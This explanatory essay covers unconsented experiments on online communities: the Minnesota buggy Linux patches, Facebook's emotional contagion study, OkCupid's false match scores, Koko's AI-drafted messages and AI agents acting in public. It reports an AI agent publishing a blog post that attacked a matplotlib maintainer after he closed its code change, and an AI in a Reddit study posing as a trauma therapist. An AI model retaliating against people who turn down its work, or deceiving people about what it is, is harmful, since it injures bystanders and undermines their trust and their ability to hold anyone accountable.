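# What unconsented experiments on online communities teach about deploying AI agents in public

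## Consent, field experiments and AI agents in public

Researchers run field experiments in people's ordinary surroundings, often without those people knowing. Online communities suit such experiments because many people talk there in the open and answer strangers, and the site keeps a record of what they write. Universities and companies have run experiments on these communities without asking the members. AI systems that act on their own now appear in the same places, sometimes as part of a study and sometimes not.

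In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers sent developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, a few short patches (proposed changes to the code) from two unfamiliar email addresses. They had planted bugs in some of them to show that such patches could slip through review. According to the French account *Retour sur l’affaire des patchs hypocrites de l’université du Minnesota*, a kernel developer suggested a better approach a week later, and a sender using the name James Bond replied that he had checked and the patch was unnecessary anyway. The researchers later reported in the university's *Full disclosure* that three of the five patches sent from the two addresses contained bugs.

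Scott Shambaugh is a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, decide which changes enter an open-source project. In February 2026, an AI agent using the account crabby-rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it was a small performance improvement in response to an issue labeled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that closing it had been routine. He asked whoever had deployed the agent to contact him, since he could not tell who that was.

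Neither reviewer had agreed to any of this. What does someone who sends a patch, a comment or an AI agent into a community owe the people who have to deal with it? Perhaps the sender should ask them first, get permission from whoever runs the community, or at least tell people afterwards. Research ethics has fairly detailed answers for scientists who study people, and these are a natural starting point even for agents that have nothing to do with science.

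### What research ethics requires

Informed consent is agreement to take part in a study, given by someone who knows what the researchers will do and what the risks are. The main US rules are the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), known as the Common Rule, which covers research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate. Researchers must explain the study's purpose, procedures, duration and foreseeable risks, and must tell people that they may refuse or stop at any time without penalty.

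An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reviews research on people before it starts. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* that the committee checks that the risks are as low as possible and reasonable given the benefits, and reads the consent forms to see whether an ordinary person could understand them. They add that such committees are far more normal in North America than elsewhere.

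A project needs this kind of review only if it counts as research on human subjects. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person about whom the researcher gathers information by communicating with them or manipulating their surroundings, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Whether a study qualifies can depend on how the words "about whom" are read. In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work*, a defence of their study, the Minnesota researchers Wu and Lu (2020) argued that they had examined the patching process and not the individuals in it. It seems at least as natural to read the study as being about those individuals, since the researchers wrote to them under false names and waited to see how they would respond.

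Deception means giving people a false belief about a study, for example through a made-up identity. It rules out fully informed consent, because people cannot agree to what a researcher is hiding. The usual remedy is debriefing, which means telling people afterwards that they were in a study and how the researchers deceived them. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, set a fairly demanding standard for debriefing in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*. She says researchers should do it as soon as possible, explain why they did not ask for consent, and let people keep their data out of the results.

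Consent is the default, but the regulations allow exceptions. A committee that advises the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave the reason in HHS's *Informed Consent and Waiver of Consent*: for some methods, settings and groups of people, the default would be inappropriate. An IRB may then grant a waiver of consent, which is permission to study people without asking them. It may also approve an altered procedure that leaves out some of the usual information. Either way it must find, and document, that the study meets all of these conditions:

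1. The study involves no more than minimal risk. The harm or discomfort to expect, in likelihood and in size, is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations and tests.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry out the study without the waiver or alteration.
3. If the study uses private information or biological samples that identify people, the researchers could not practicably do it with the identities removed.
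4. The waiver or alteration will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive further relevant information afterwards.

Older descriptions, including Sen and colleagues', list only four conditions because the one on identities was added in a revision with a general compliance date of January 2019. The debriefing condition is looser than Hurst's standard. It requires debriefing only "whenever appropriate", so the board can decide that none is needed, and it includes no right to withdraw data.

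### The conditions at work on an invented study

Suppose a sociologist wants to know whether beginners on a gardening forum get more help when they thank people in advance. She opens 40 accounts under invented names and posts 200 ordinary questions about tomatoes, half of them with a line of thanks. Then she counts the replies from members, who believe that real beginners are asking.

The minimal-risk requirement looks easy to meet, because answering a beginner takes a few minutes and people on gardening forums do it every day. She also has a decent case that the study would be impracticable with full consent. Members who know that somebody is testing their response to thanks will respond differently, and old threads can't isolate the effect of thanks because polite beginners may also ask clearer questions. A careful board would still ask whether she could invite members to sign up for "a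 study of this forum, some time this year", with the details to follow. If enough of them agreed, she could use an altered consent procedure and would not need a full waiver.

The researcher can avoid recording identities by storing a number for each thread and leaving out the usernames. Debriefing is easy too, since she can post a note in each of the 200 threads and message everyone who answered. People will disagree about whether the study harms members' rights and welfare. If the forum forbids fake accounts, its members have lost nothing tangible, but they joined on the promise that they would be talking to real people, and the regulation doesn't settle whether breaking that promise affects their rights. A board would probably grant the waiver, though it might well tell her to ask the moderators first.

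If the beginner in the posts were instead a widow trying to keep her late husband's garden alive, and the sociologist were measuring sympathy, the procedure would be the same but the risk would be higher. Some of the people who answer will have lost a husband or wife themselves, and a few may write about it at length to someone who does not exist. Telling them so afterwards could hurt more than the original exchange. Hurst made a similar distinction when an interviewer asked her about a University of Zurich experiment on the discussion site Reddit, in which an AI had posed as a trauma therapist. She thought that probably took the study out of the low-risk category, because people do not share traumatic events in their everyday life.

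### Why online communities strain the rules

The rules fit a clinic better than a forum, partly because forum posts are mostly public and the Common Rule is lenient towards researchers who only observe public behaviour. Such a study is exempt from most of the requirements if, for instance, the researcher records nothing that readily identifies anyone. Reading the tomato threads could fall under that exemption, but posting invented questions in them goes beyond observing. Because anyone may read the threads, it is easy to assume that anyone may also experiment in them.

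Pseudonyms offer some protection, but a username that someone has used for ten years carries a reputation, and a search for one quoted sentence can lead back to it. Shambaugh wondered how many people reuse usernames without realizing that an AI could link their accounts. If he is right about that ability, a dataset that identified nobody when the board approved it may identify people later. Pseudonyms also prevent researchers from knowing whether the person answering is fifteen years old or recently bereaved, and researchers cannot debrief someone who has abandoned their account. Sen and colleagues note that debriefing has practical limits in large or anonymous online studies, yet boards rely on it to make up for the missing consent.

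Moderators and maintainers, many of them unpaid, decide what a community lets in. Hurst argued that anyone who does research in a community also needs the consent of its authority. She said the rule was meant for rural communities but applies equally to a school, where a researcher asks the administration before turning up. Community permission is separate from informed consent, and neither can replace the other. Approval from the gardening forum's moderators does not mean that any individual member has agreed, and a hundred members who sign up have not consented for the rest or waived the forum's rules.

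Researchers can sometimes ask a community for permission even when asking each participant would ruin the experiment. In an apology reproduced by the Linux news site It's FOSS, the Minnesota researchers explained that they had not asked the maintainers because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout" for the bad patches. That is a sound reason not to warn each reviewer, but a weaker one for not asking anyone at all. Companies face the same problem when they send their own staff fake phishing emails. According to a commenter under *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on the news site LWN, somebody senior authorises the exercise, and employees have usually accepted terms that allow for monitoring. An open-source project has no such employment terms, but a researcher could still ask one or two of its senior people and leave the other reviewers unaware. In a small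 project, though, the person with the authority to say yes may also be the only reviewer.

The last difficulty is that individuals give consent, but a forum experiment affects a group. Many more members may read the thread than answer the invented widow. If the deception comes out, all of them have some reason to doubt the next widow, who may be real. Medical researchers who deliberately infect volunteers have to watch for spread to people outside the trial, and Sen and colleagues want social researchers to borrow from that approach. The five waiver conditions don't directly require researchers to consider people outside the study. They refer to risk to "the subjects", and someone who only reads the thread may not count as one.

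### Agents, operators and bystanders

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, an email account or a code-hosting account. The software around the model gives it the goal and a list of the tools. The model writes out a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. This cycle can continue for days if nobody stops it.

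The developer trains the model. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent running and gives it its goal. A bystander is anyone the agent affects who neither runs it nor agreed to deal with it. A company that runs an agent on its own model is both developer and operator. In the matplotlib case, Shambaugh was the bystander, and he knew neither the developer nor the operator. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, with a choice of commercial or open models and a file that describes the agent's personality. Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys an agent is in theory responsible for what it does, but that in practice it is impossible to find out whose computer it runs on. Judging by the title of one of his later posts, the operator did eventually come forward, so finding out depended on the operator's willingness to tell.

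An operator resembles a researcher running a field experiment, but may not know what bystanders received. The Minnesota researchers wrote their patches themselves and knew what was wrong with each. According to Shambaugh, people start OpenClaw agents and come back a week later to see what they have done. Ethics committees face a similar problem when a study uses AI to write to people, because they approve a procedure without seeing the sentences it will produce. Hurst conceded that, had she sat on the committee for the Reddit study, she might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a therapist or an abuse victim.

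A bystander is not the same as a human subject. An operator who only wants code merged, and is not trying to produce generalizable knowledge, is not doing research as the Common Rule defines it and has no IRB to apply to. A bystander could still hope for disclosure, meaning that someone tells them they are dealing with an AI agent and who runs it.

Programs have passed for people in public since at least the 1980s, when one posted as Mark V. Shaney, a pun on "Markov chain", to net.singles, a discussion group on the pre-web network Usenet. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) retells the story. Rob Pike designed the system, Bruce Ellis did the coding, and Don Mitchell wrote the part that generated text. The program listed every run of three words in the group's posts. It started from two words, picked at random a word that had followed that pair in the list,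 and repeated the process with the newest two. The results were odd, but many readers took Mark for a real person. Pike (2025), in *Mark V Shaney*, recalled that when some regulars planned a dinner at a computing conference, someone asked whether Mark was attending and would like to join.

Mark V. Shaney was not an agent by the definition above because it had no goal, but it had operators and bystanders, and its readers got no disclosure. The linguist Mark Liberman brought it up in July 2026 because Pike had been furious the previous December with AI Village, a project that runs AI agents in public. Liberman sympathised with Pike, but thought it fair to mention Pike's own earlier role in Mark V. Shaney.

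### What "unconsented" means

Mark V. Shaney's posts, the tomato questions and the Linux patches were all unconsented, meaning that nobody obtained the agreement of the people who received them. That alone does not settle whether anyone did wrong. A study with a valid consent waiver is still unconsented, as is one that the moderators approved.

LWN readers argued in the comments on the Linux affair about whether experiments without consent are always wrong. One called the outrage manufactured, since shops vary their prices to see what sells and employers send fake phishing emails, and nobody equates either with drugging someone. A researcher who had been among the first to complain about the study replied that any harmful effect of an experiment without consent is unethical, including wasted time, and that price experiments are questionable too. That position is consistent, but it condemns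 minor cases along with serious ones and gives little help in telling them apart. Sen and colleagues report a more permissive argument, that carefully evaluated research without consent can be acceptable when the public interest is at stake, or when consent is impossible to get and taking part leaves people's autonomy intact.

There is less room for dispute about who should judge whether an experiment on people is ethical. The complainant insisted that a research group cannot make that judgment about its own experiments. Wu and Lu did not apply for ethics approval at the outset because they did not think they were studying people. They later came to much the same view as the complainant, and advised others to go to the IRB whenever a study might involve human subjects "in any form".

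## Experiments that companies ran on their own users

A company that experiments on its own users does not have to evade moderators, because it runs the site. It usually runs A/B tests, showing one version to a randomly chosen group and another version to a second group, then comparing what the two groups do. Most of these tests are mundane. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2014), a health law centre at Harvard, Google once ran 41 experiments to find the shade of blue that made people most likely to click on ads. Facebook, the dating site OkCupid and the peer-support service Koko ran tests that affected their users in more personal ways.

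### Facebook's emotional contagion study

From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread between users through text. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in PNAS, in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and Jeffrey Hancock was at Cornell University, where Jamie Guillory was his graduate student at the time of the study.

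A Facebook user's friends write more posts than the user could read, so an algorithm chooses which ones appear in the feed. The researchers added a filter that removed some positive posts from one group's feeds and some negative posts from another's. Software counted a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. Each time a user opened the feed, every post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Omitted posts stayed on the friends' own pages and could appear in the feed later. The filter did not affect private messages.

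Seeing fewer posts might change how people write, regardless of what the missing posts said, so each experimental group had a control group whose feeds lost posts at random. The two control groups lost different amounts because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and 22.4% contained negative ones. If a user lost a tenth of the positive posts, or 4.68% of the whole feed, the matching control user lost 4.68% of all posts. For a tenth of the negative posts, the figure was 2.24%.

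The researchers then ran the same word count on the users' own posts. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least one status update that week, totaling more than 122 million words. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in people's updates fell by 0.1 percentage points compared with the control group, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06.

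A drop of 0.1 percentage points is one positive word in a thousand. The average person in the study wrote about 200 words that week, so the drop amounted to roughly one fewer positive word for every five people. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations, equivalent to a difference of about a millimetre and a half between the average heights of two groups of men. The filter had a bigger effect on how much people wrote. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 3% fewer words.

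Kramer and colleagues argued that such small effects still matter on a site of Facebook's size. They estimated that even their smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. They also pointed to the link between emotions and physical health. It is therefore awkward to defend the study as harmless because its effect was tiny, when part of the case for publishing it was that tiny effects add up.

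It is harder to tell whether anyone felt worse. A user whose feed has turned gloomy might hold back a cheerful holiday photo out of tact and feel no different. The researchers thought imitation could not fully explain the results, because hiding negative posts also made people write more positive words, but they only measured words. An average also can't show whether a few people had a bad week. Anyone who viewed Facebook in English was eligible, so the sample presumably included people with depression, some of whom had most of their friends' good news hidden for seven days.

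The friends whose posts disappeared did not count as participants. Someone who wrote that a parent had died would probably have used a negative word, so some of the people who might have replied would not have seen the post in their feeds.

### How the study avoided review, and what followed

Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. That falls well short of informed consent, because nobody in the study knew it was happening.

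Cornell's IRB did not review the experiment either. It determined that the project fell outside the university's human research programme, which is different from finding it exempt, because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. The Common Rule did not bind Facebook, as a private company. Yet the paper credits all three authors with designing the research, and only Kramer with carrying it out. On that reading of the rules, an academic can help plan an experiment on people, leave a company to run it, and write up the results without an ethics committee reviewing the plan.

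The outcry after publication centred on the lack of consent and outside review, according to *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*. Some critics wanted PNAS to retract the paper. The journal's editor-in-chief instead published a notice, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). Verma wrote that PNAS policy was to follow the Common Rule, that Facebook had been under no obligation to do so, and that the editors had thought it appropriate to publish the paper. Verma added that it was "nevertheless a matter of concern" that the data collection might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. The notice did not dispute the findings.

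Facebook and the paper's lead author both apologised, and one of the researchers received hundreds of worried emails from the public, according to *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019). The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn said in Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?* that several firms that had been running experiments with academics decided to stop. They had a reason to, since Facebook got into trouble for asking a scientific question and publishing the answer. The Petrie-Flom Center observed that there would have been no controversy if Facebook had studied how to manipulate its users' emotions purely for its own purposes.

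### OkCupid's false match scores

OkCupid gave each pair of users a percentage score for compatibility. On July 28, 2014, its co-founder cheerfully described the site's tests on its members in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014). In one test, the site told pairs with a true score of about 30% that they were a 90% match or better. It also told some 90% pairs that they were only 30% matches (Refinery29, 2014). People who believed they were well matched made more effort to start a relationship, even when the algorithm rated them a poor match, according to International Business Times' *OKCupid Admits Deliberately Mismatching Singles in Psychological Experiment*.

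OkCupid had good reason to ask whether good matches get on well only because the site tells them they will, since the algorithm would then be worth very little. But it could have answered part of that question without lying, by showing some pairs no score and checking whether the 90% pairs still did better than the 30% ones. Facebook had withheld true posts, whereas OkCupid gave people false information about their compatibility, which they had come to the site to find out.

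Rudder defended the experiments by saying that no website really knows what it is doing, that most ideas are bad, and that companies use experiments to separate the good ideas from the bad. He added that anyone who uses the internet is in hundreds of experiments at any moment. When an interviewer asked whether he had thought of hiring an ethicist to vet the tests, he replied, "To wring his hands all day for a hundred thousand dollars a year?" PressThink's *Listener's guide to Christian Rudder explaining why OkCupid experimented with unwitting users* (2014) records the exchange.

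### Koko's AI-written support messages

Koko is a nonprofit service on which people ask for emotional support and other users reply. On January 6, 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced in a Twitter thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*, that Koko had tried using OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to help write replies. Gizmodo explained that a helper could ask "Koko Bot" for a draft and then edit, send or reject it. The trial covered about 30,000 messages. Recipients rated the AI-drafted messages significantly higher than messages that people wrote alone, and response times halved.

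The advantage in ratings disappeared once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages, and Morris said that simulated empathy felt strange and empty. Academics, journalists and other technologists accused him of experimenting on vulnerable people without their consent. Morris called the dispute a misunderstanding. He told Gizmodo Australia that Koko explained the bot when people signed up and that each message the bot helped write was labelled "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

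That label probably told recipients little. They got no further explanation of what Koko Bot was, according to *ChatGPT used by mental health technology application in an AI experiment* (2023). Morris's own result also counts against him, because recipients would have had no reason to change their opinion later if the label had already made clear that an AI drafted the message. Koko did disclose the bot's involvement, unlike Facebook and OkCupid in their tests, but it seems to have used words that many readers could not interpret.

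### The case for testing

Relias Media's *Special Report* noted that the ethicist Michelle Meyer answered the Facebook study's critics as early as July 2014. Her argument starts from the premise that when companies aren't experimenting, they change their products for everyone at once, often on a hunch, and don't ask for consent to that either. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) restates the argument.

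Facebook's feed always leaves out some posts, so somebody has to decide how much good and bad news gets through. Before 2012 there was good reason to worry that gloomy posts might make users unhappy, and also that friends' happy posts might make users' own lives look poor by comparison. Facebook could have picked one theory and rearranged everyone's feed to suit it. A test instead gives some users one arrangement and the rest another. Every user gets a feed that the company could have imposed on everyone, users have no less say than before, and the company learns something about which feed is worse. Anyone who condemns the test ought to condemn the untested change at least as strongly, but hardly anyone does.

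Meyer and colleagues describe a case where a test showed that a plausible hunch was wrong. The education company Pearson randomly assigned schools to different versions of its teaching software. Two versions showed students encouraging messages and a third showed none. The students who got no encouragement attempted more problems. The press criticised Pearson for experimenting on students. But if the company had trusted its instincts instead of running the test, it might well have given everyone the worse version, and probably nobody would have complained.

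This argument is strong, but it applies only when the company would be entitled to give either version to everybody. OkCupid's test fails that condition, because a dating site that told all its 30% pairs they were 90% matches would be lying to its customers, and a control group doesn't make the lie acceptable. Koko comes closer to meeting it, since a support service could reasonably offer AI drafts to all its helpers, provided the people receiving them understood what they were reading. Facebook is somewhere in between. Kramer and colleagues presented the study as one of the site's continual tests of what users find engaging, but the company probably would not announce a feature that hides friends' good news.

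If a test and an untested launch are morally alike, one could also conclude that launches need more scrutiny, instead of concluding that tests need less. Defenders of the comparison may not want that conclusion, but Meyer and colleagues partly grant it. They write that it is often perfectly reasonable to insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy.

### Experiments on the dislike of experiments

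Meyer and colleagues also ran 16 studies, with 5,873 participants, to find out whether people object to an experiment comparing two policies they would accept separately. In the first, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some read that he had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, others that he put up posters, and others that he ran an experiment assigning patients at random to one or the other. Participants rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The average rating was 3.93 for the badge, 4.35 for the poster and 2.74 for the experiment.

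The pattern appeared in six of seven further scenarios, including retirement plans and self-driving cars, though the effect was less than half as large. It also appeared among healthcare workers. In one variant, patients at a walk-in clinic already got drug A or drug B depending on which doctor was free, so their treatment was a matter of chance with or without an experiment. People still rated the experiment lower, though in a repeat on another survey platform the difference was small and narrowly missed statistical significance. When participants explained their ratings in four of the studies, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made that complaint, even though nobody had asked those patients either.

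Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) had come to the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition*. In six studies, people accepted a corporate experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it, even if the experiment involved deception and lacked consent. If they rejected one of the policies, they rejected the experiment too, though less strongly than the policy itself. Simonsohn's example is an employer who wants staff to go to the gym. People don't mind a test of small payments for going, but they hate a test of fines for staying away because they hate the fines.

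In *Experimentation Aversion* (2019), the same three researchers, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, argued that Meyer's team had made the wrong comparison. They gave the example of two desserts, one containing dairy, which 30% of people can't eat, and one containing peanuts, which another 30% can't eat. An experiment that handed out one or the other at random would be objectionable to 60% of diners, even if none of them had anything against experiments. In Meyer's retirement scenario, 19.4% of participants objected to each policy and 36.8% to the experiment, which is roughly what this explanation would predict if different people disliked each policy.

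A proper test would compare each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the policy they liked less. Each of Meyer's participants had rated only one option, so the critics simulated the pairs using new data on how strongly people's ratings of two policies correlate. In the seven scenarios they re-analysed, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the less-liked policy 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They left out the hospital and drug scenarios, which they thought had another flaw, because only readers in the experiment condition learn that the director had two ways of saving lives and withheld one from each patient.

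Meyer's team then ran the test with real pairs of policies. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), 1,955 people rated both policies and the experiment in one of five scenarios. In four of the five, the experiment scored below people's own least-liked policy. About a quarter of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which the desserts example can't explain. But 37% ranked the experiment best of the three options and 44% ranked it worst, so the public seems more divided than hostile.

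Later work has not settled how general the effect is. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports that in 2023 Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis found the effect when they repeated one of the original studies exactly, but not in six versions with altered wording and more response options. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the six versions changed too many things at once to tell which change had mattered.

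People's stated views on experiments may also differ from their choices. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about ways to run a scheme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. Only 39% picked an experiment as the morally most appropriate option. In a separate group, whose votes could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment. Those voters had a reason to want the information, because they could earn money later by predicting how well each policy worked. They were also experimenting on other people, so the result is weak evidence of how they would feel if they were among the 200 households.

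Some people do object to experiments as such, but how many depends heavily on the scenario and the wording. Both camps agree that people object to experiments that include something objectionable in itself. Simonsohn thinks Facebook made this mistake, because users would have disliked a sadder feed even more if everyone had received it. He advises companies to test only policies that users would accept outside an experiment, and to survey users if in doubt. That is a sensible minimum, but users who would reject a policy haven't consented to it just because a survey shows that most would accept it.

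The defence also depends on the company's authority over its own product. Facebook has to choose some order for its feed, whether or not it tests the alternatives. The Minnesota researchers had no such decision to make about Linux, and without their experiment the developers would have received fewer bad patches.

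## False patches sent to Linux maintainers

The Minnesota experiment came from a research group that had spent about five years finding and fixing bugs in the Linux kernel. Kangjie Lu, an assistant professor, and Qiushi Wu, a graduate student, wanted to know why reviewers sometimes let harmful patches through, and whether someone could exploit this. Most of their work involved no deception. They collected 138 old patches by other people that had introduced bugs, and studied what had made the bugs hard to spot. They then added a live test to show that the danger was practical.

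For the test, the researchers picked three minor bugs already in the kernel. They wrote a flawed fix for each and had a correct one ready. They kept each flawed fix under five lines so that reviewers would lose little time.

Kernel developers email their patches to public lists, where maintainers comment on them before anyone adds the code to a repository. As soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers planned to reveal the bug, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch, and hand over the correct one. Wu and Lu reported that in all three cases the maintainers had confirmed they would not apply the patches. The researchers also used a random email account to protect the reviewers, who might otherwise have been traced through the researchers' messages.

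### What happened to the patches

In *Trust and the Linux kernel* (2025), Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, went through all five patches the researchers had sent from their false identities.

| Sent in 2020 | What the patch contained | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 4 | A genuine fix, sent from the wrong account | Developers ignored it because the author name was invalid |
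| August 9 | A bug | The maintainer rejected it at once |
| August 20 | A valid change that the researchers had meant to be harmful | A maintainer accepted it, and developers later removed it because the name was false |
| August 20 | A bug | The maintainer saw that it was wrong and offered solutions, but the sender ignored them |
| August 21 | A bug | The maintainer saw that it was wrong and offered solutions, and the sender apologised |

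Wu and Lu insisted in December 2020 that no bad patch had become a commit, meaning a change recorded in a repository. Kroah-Hartman counts one accepted patch out of the four in the study. Both can be right, but only because the accepted patch was harmless. The researchers had tried and failed to plant a bug in it, and according to Kroah-Hartman, they still described it as a bad patch in their paper. The Technical Advisory Board of the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the kernel's development, later confirmed that maintainers had rejected every patch with a real planted vulnerability. In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the research team agreed with the board's account but added that none of the four patches had passed review, which seems to be wrong about the accepted one.

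The accepted patch also casts doubt on the safeguards. If the researchers thought it was harmful when the maintainer accepted it, they failed to stop it as they should have, and only their own mistake kept a planted bug out of Linux. Kroah-Hartman added "We got lucky" after concluding that the kernel's development model works.

He also complained that the paper left out the fact that maintainers had caught all the bad patches. In an update that the Slashdot user destinyland quoted in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, LWN reported that maintainers had accepted none of the three, but had not always rejected them because of the planted bug. This makes no difference to Linux users, but it matters for the study because a reviewer who rejects a patch for some other fault might accept a tidier one with the same hidden bug.

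In LWN's *Comments on "Looking back at the UMN episode"* (2021), a developer who reviewed one of the patches recalled finding several faults in it. The researchers replied that the reviewer had missed the one they planted. The reviewer told them the planted fault was not a bug, but they did not accept this. With only three patches, each such dispute changes the result considerably, and the blogger Derek Jones thought the sample was too small for any meaningful statistics.

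### An ethics board consulted too late

In November 2020 Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, had already accepted it. Sarah Jamie Lewis, who runs a privacy research organisation, publicly questioned the paper's ethics. On December 1 she and three other security specialists, including Linderud and Torres-Arias, wrote to the conference chairs. In their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, they objected that they could find no sign of ethics review. They warned that some systems automatically copy patches into other versions of the kernel, and may copy a bad patch without its later correction.

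The researchers went to the university's IRB only after these complaints. According to Wu and Lu, the board decided that the study was "not human research" and issued a "formal IRB exempt letter". Those are two different findings, since exempt research still involves human subjects. When the Linux Foundation later challenged the university, the university still maintained that the study had no human subjects.

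The university may have had a financial reason to take that position. A commenter under *The TAB report on the UMN affair* wrote that the National Science Foundation, a US federal agency, had funded the work. If so, the university could not argue that the Common Rule didn't apply to it, as one could for Facebook. It had to argue that the maintainers were not subjects. The commenter thought that admitting they were could have forced the university to repay the grant.

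Asking the board earlier might not have helped the maintainers much. When it did look at the study, it decided the work was outside its remit. Michael Oakes, who was about to become Minnesota's interim vice-president for research, had led IRBs for 20 years. Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021) reports that he thought it misguided to apply IRB procedures to computer science experiments and wanted the department to supervise them. But the department's leaders, Heimdahl and Terveen, wrote in *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (April 21, 2021) that they had learned the details of the study that day.

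### The unrelated patches that led to the ban

On April 6, 2021, the group sent the kernel developers five new patches unrelated to the 2020 study. Aditya Pakki, another student in the group, had written a program to find bugs in code automatically, and the patches were meant to fix those bugs. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) reports that one developer questioned a patch of Pakki's the next day and another rejected it the day after.

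On April 20 Kroah-Hartman told Pakki to stop sending "known-invalid patches" and accused Lu of playing games with the review process to get a paper. Pakki denied this but admitted that the program's sensitivity was "obviously not great". Kroah-Hartman did not believe him and told maintainers to reject anything from a University of Minnesota address unless the sender could prove that the patch was a valid fix. He also prepared to undo 190 earlier patches from the university and set aside another 68 for manual review.

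Pakki was telling the truth. The TAB said on April 22 that the recent patches appeared to be in good faith, and nobody has since shown otherwise. Kroah-Hartman's suspicion was still reasonable, because the same group had sent false patches the summer before and had never published a list of them. A reviewer had no quick way to tell a planted bug from a careless one. Careless bugs were a burden too, and a commenter under the TAB report objected that reviewers were not beta-testers for the group's research.

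The ban is harder to defend as a security measure, because it would not have stopped the study, whose patches came from Gmail accounts. It also covered a whole university, most of whose members had never heard of the study. Edge called the damage to the rest of the university "obviously unfair" but saw no workable alternative. The affair probably also hurt people with no link to Minnesota. The kernel developer Guenter Roeck told Lu that it had left him much less inclined to accept small fixes from strangers, and many people start contributing to open-source projects by submitting such fixes.

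### Demands, apology and withdrawal

Mike Dolan, a senior vice-president of the Linux Foundation, wrote to the University of Minnesota on April 23. TechRadar's *Linux Foundation demands action from university found meddling with kernel* quotes him saying that kernel developers "are not test subjects". According to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*, he asked for enough information to identify all deliberately vulnerable code from any of the university's experiments, in Linux or elsewhere. He also asked the researchers to withdraw from formal publication any work based on experiments on people who had not consented. He wrote that the university's ethics reviews should normally ensure consent in future.

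Lu, Wu and Pakki apologised the next day in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021). They conceded that they should have found a way to consult the community and get its permission. They said they could not yet release the three bad patches because doing so would identify the reviewers who had replied to them. They were asking those reviewers for consent to release the patches, though they had not asked for their consent to take part in the experiment. Kroah-Hartman thanked the researchers and said there was nothing more to discuss until the university had met the foundation's demands.

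Wu and Lu withdrew the paper on April 26. According to Kroah-Hartman, the conference was going to revoke it hours later. In their letter to the chairs, Wu and Lu (2021) said they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or have other researchers use it as a model. The conference later announced reforms. On April 27 the university published details of the patches and promised ethics training for its faculty in the coming academic year.

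### Checking 435 earlier commits

Meanwhile kernel developers were going through the university's past contributions. The TAB published the results on May 5, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* lists them. Of 435 commits:

- 349 were correct
- 39 were wrong and still needed fixing
- 25 had faults that later commits had already fixed
- 12 no longer mattered
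- 9 dated from before the research group existed
- 1 was a commit that its author wanted removed

About 15% were therefore faulty, though Kroah-Hartman says roughly 20% in his talk. In April he had called the university's submissions "almost universally wrong", which was far from true. Almost all the changes were to obscure drivers, the parts of the kernel that operate particular hardware.

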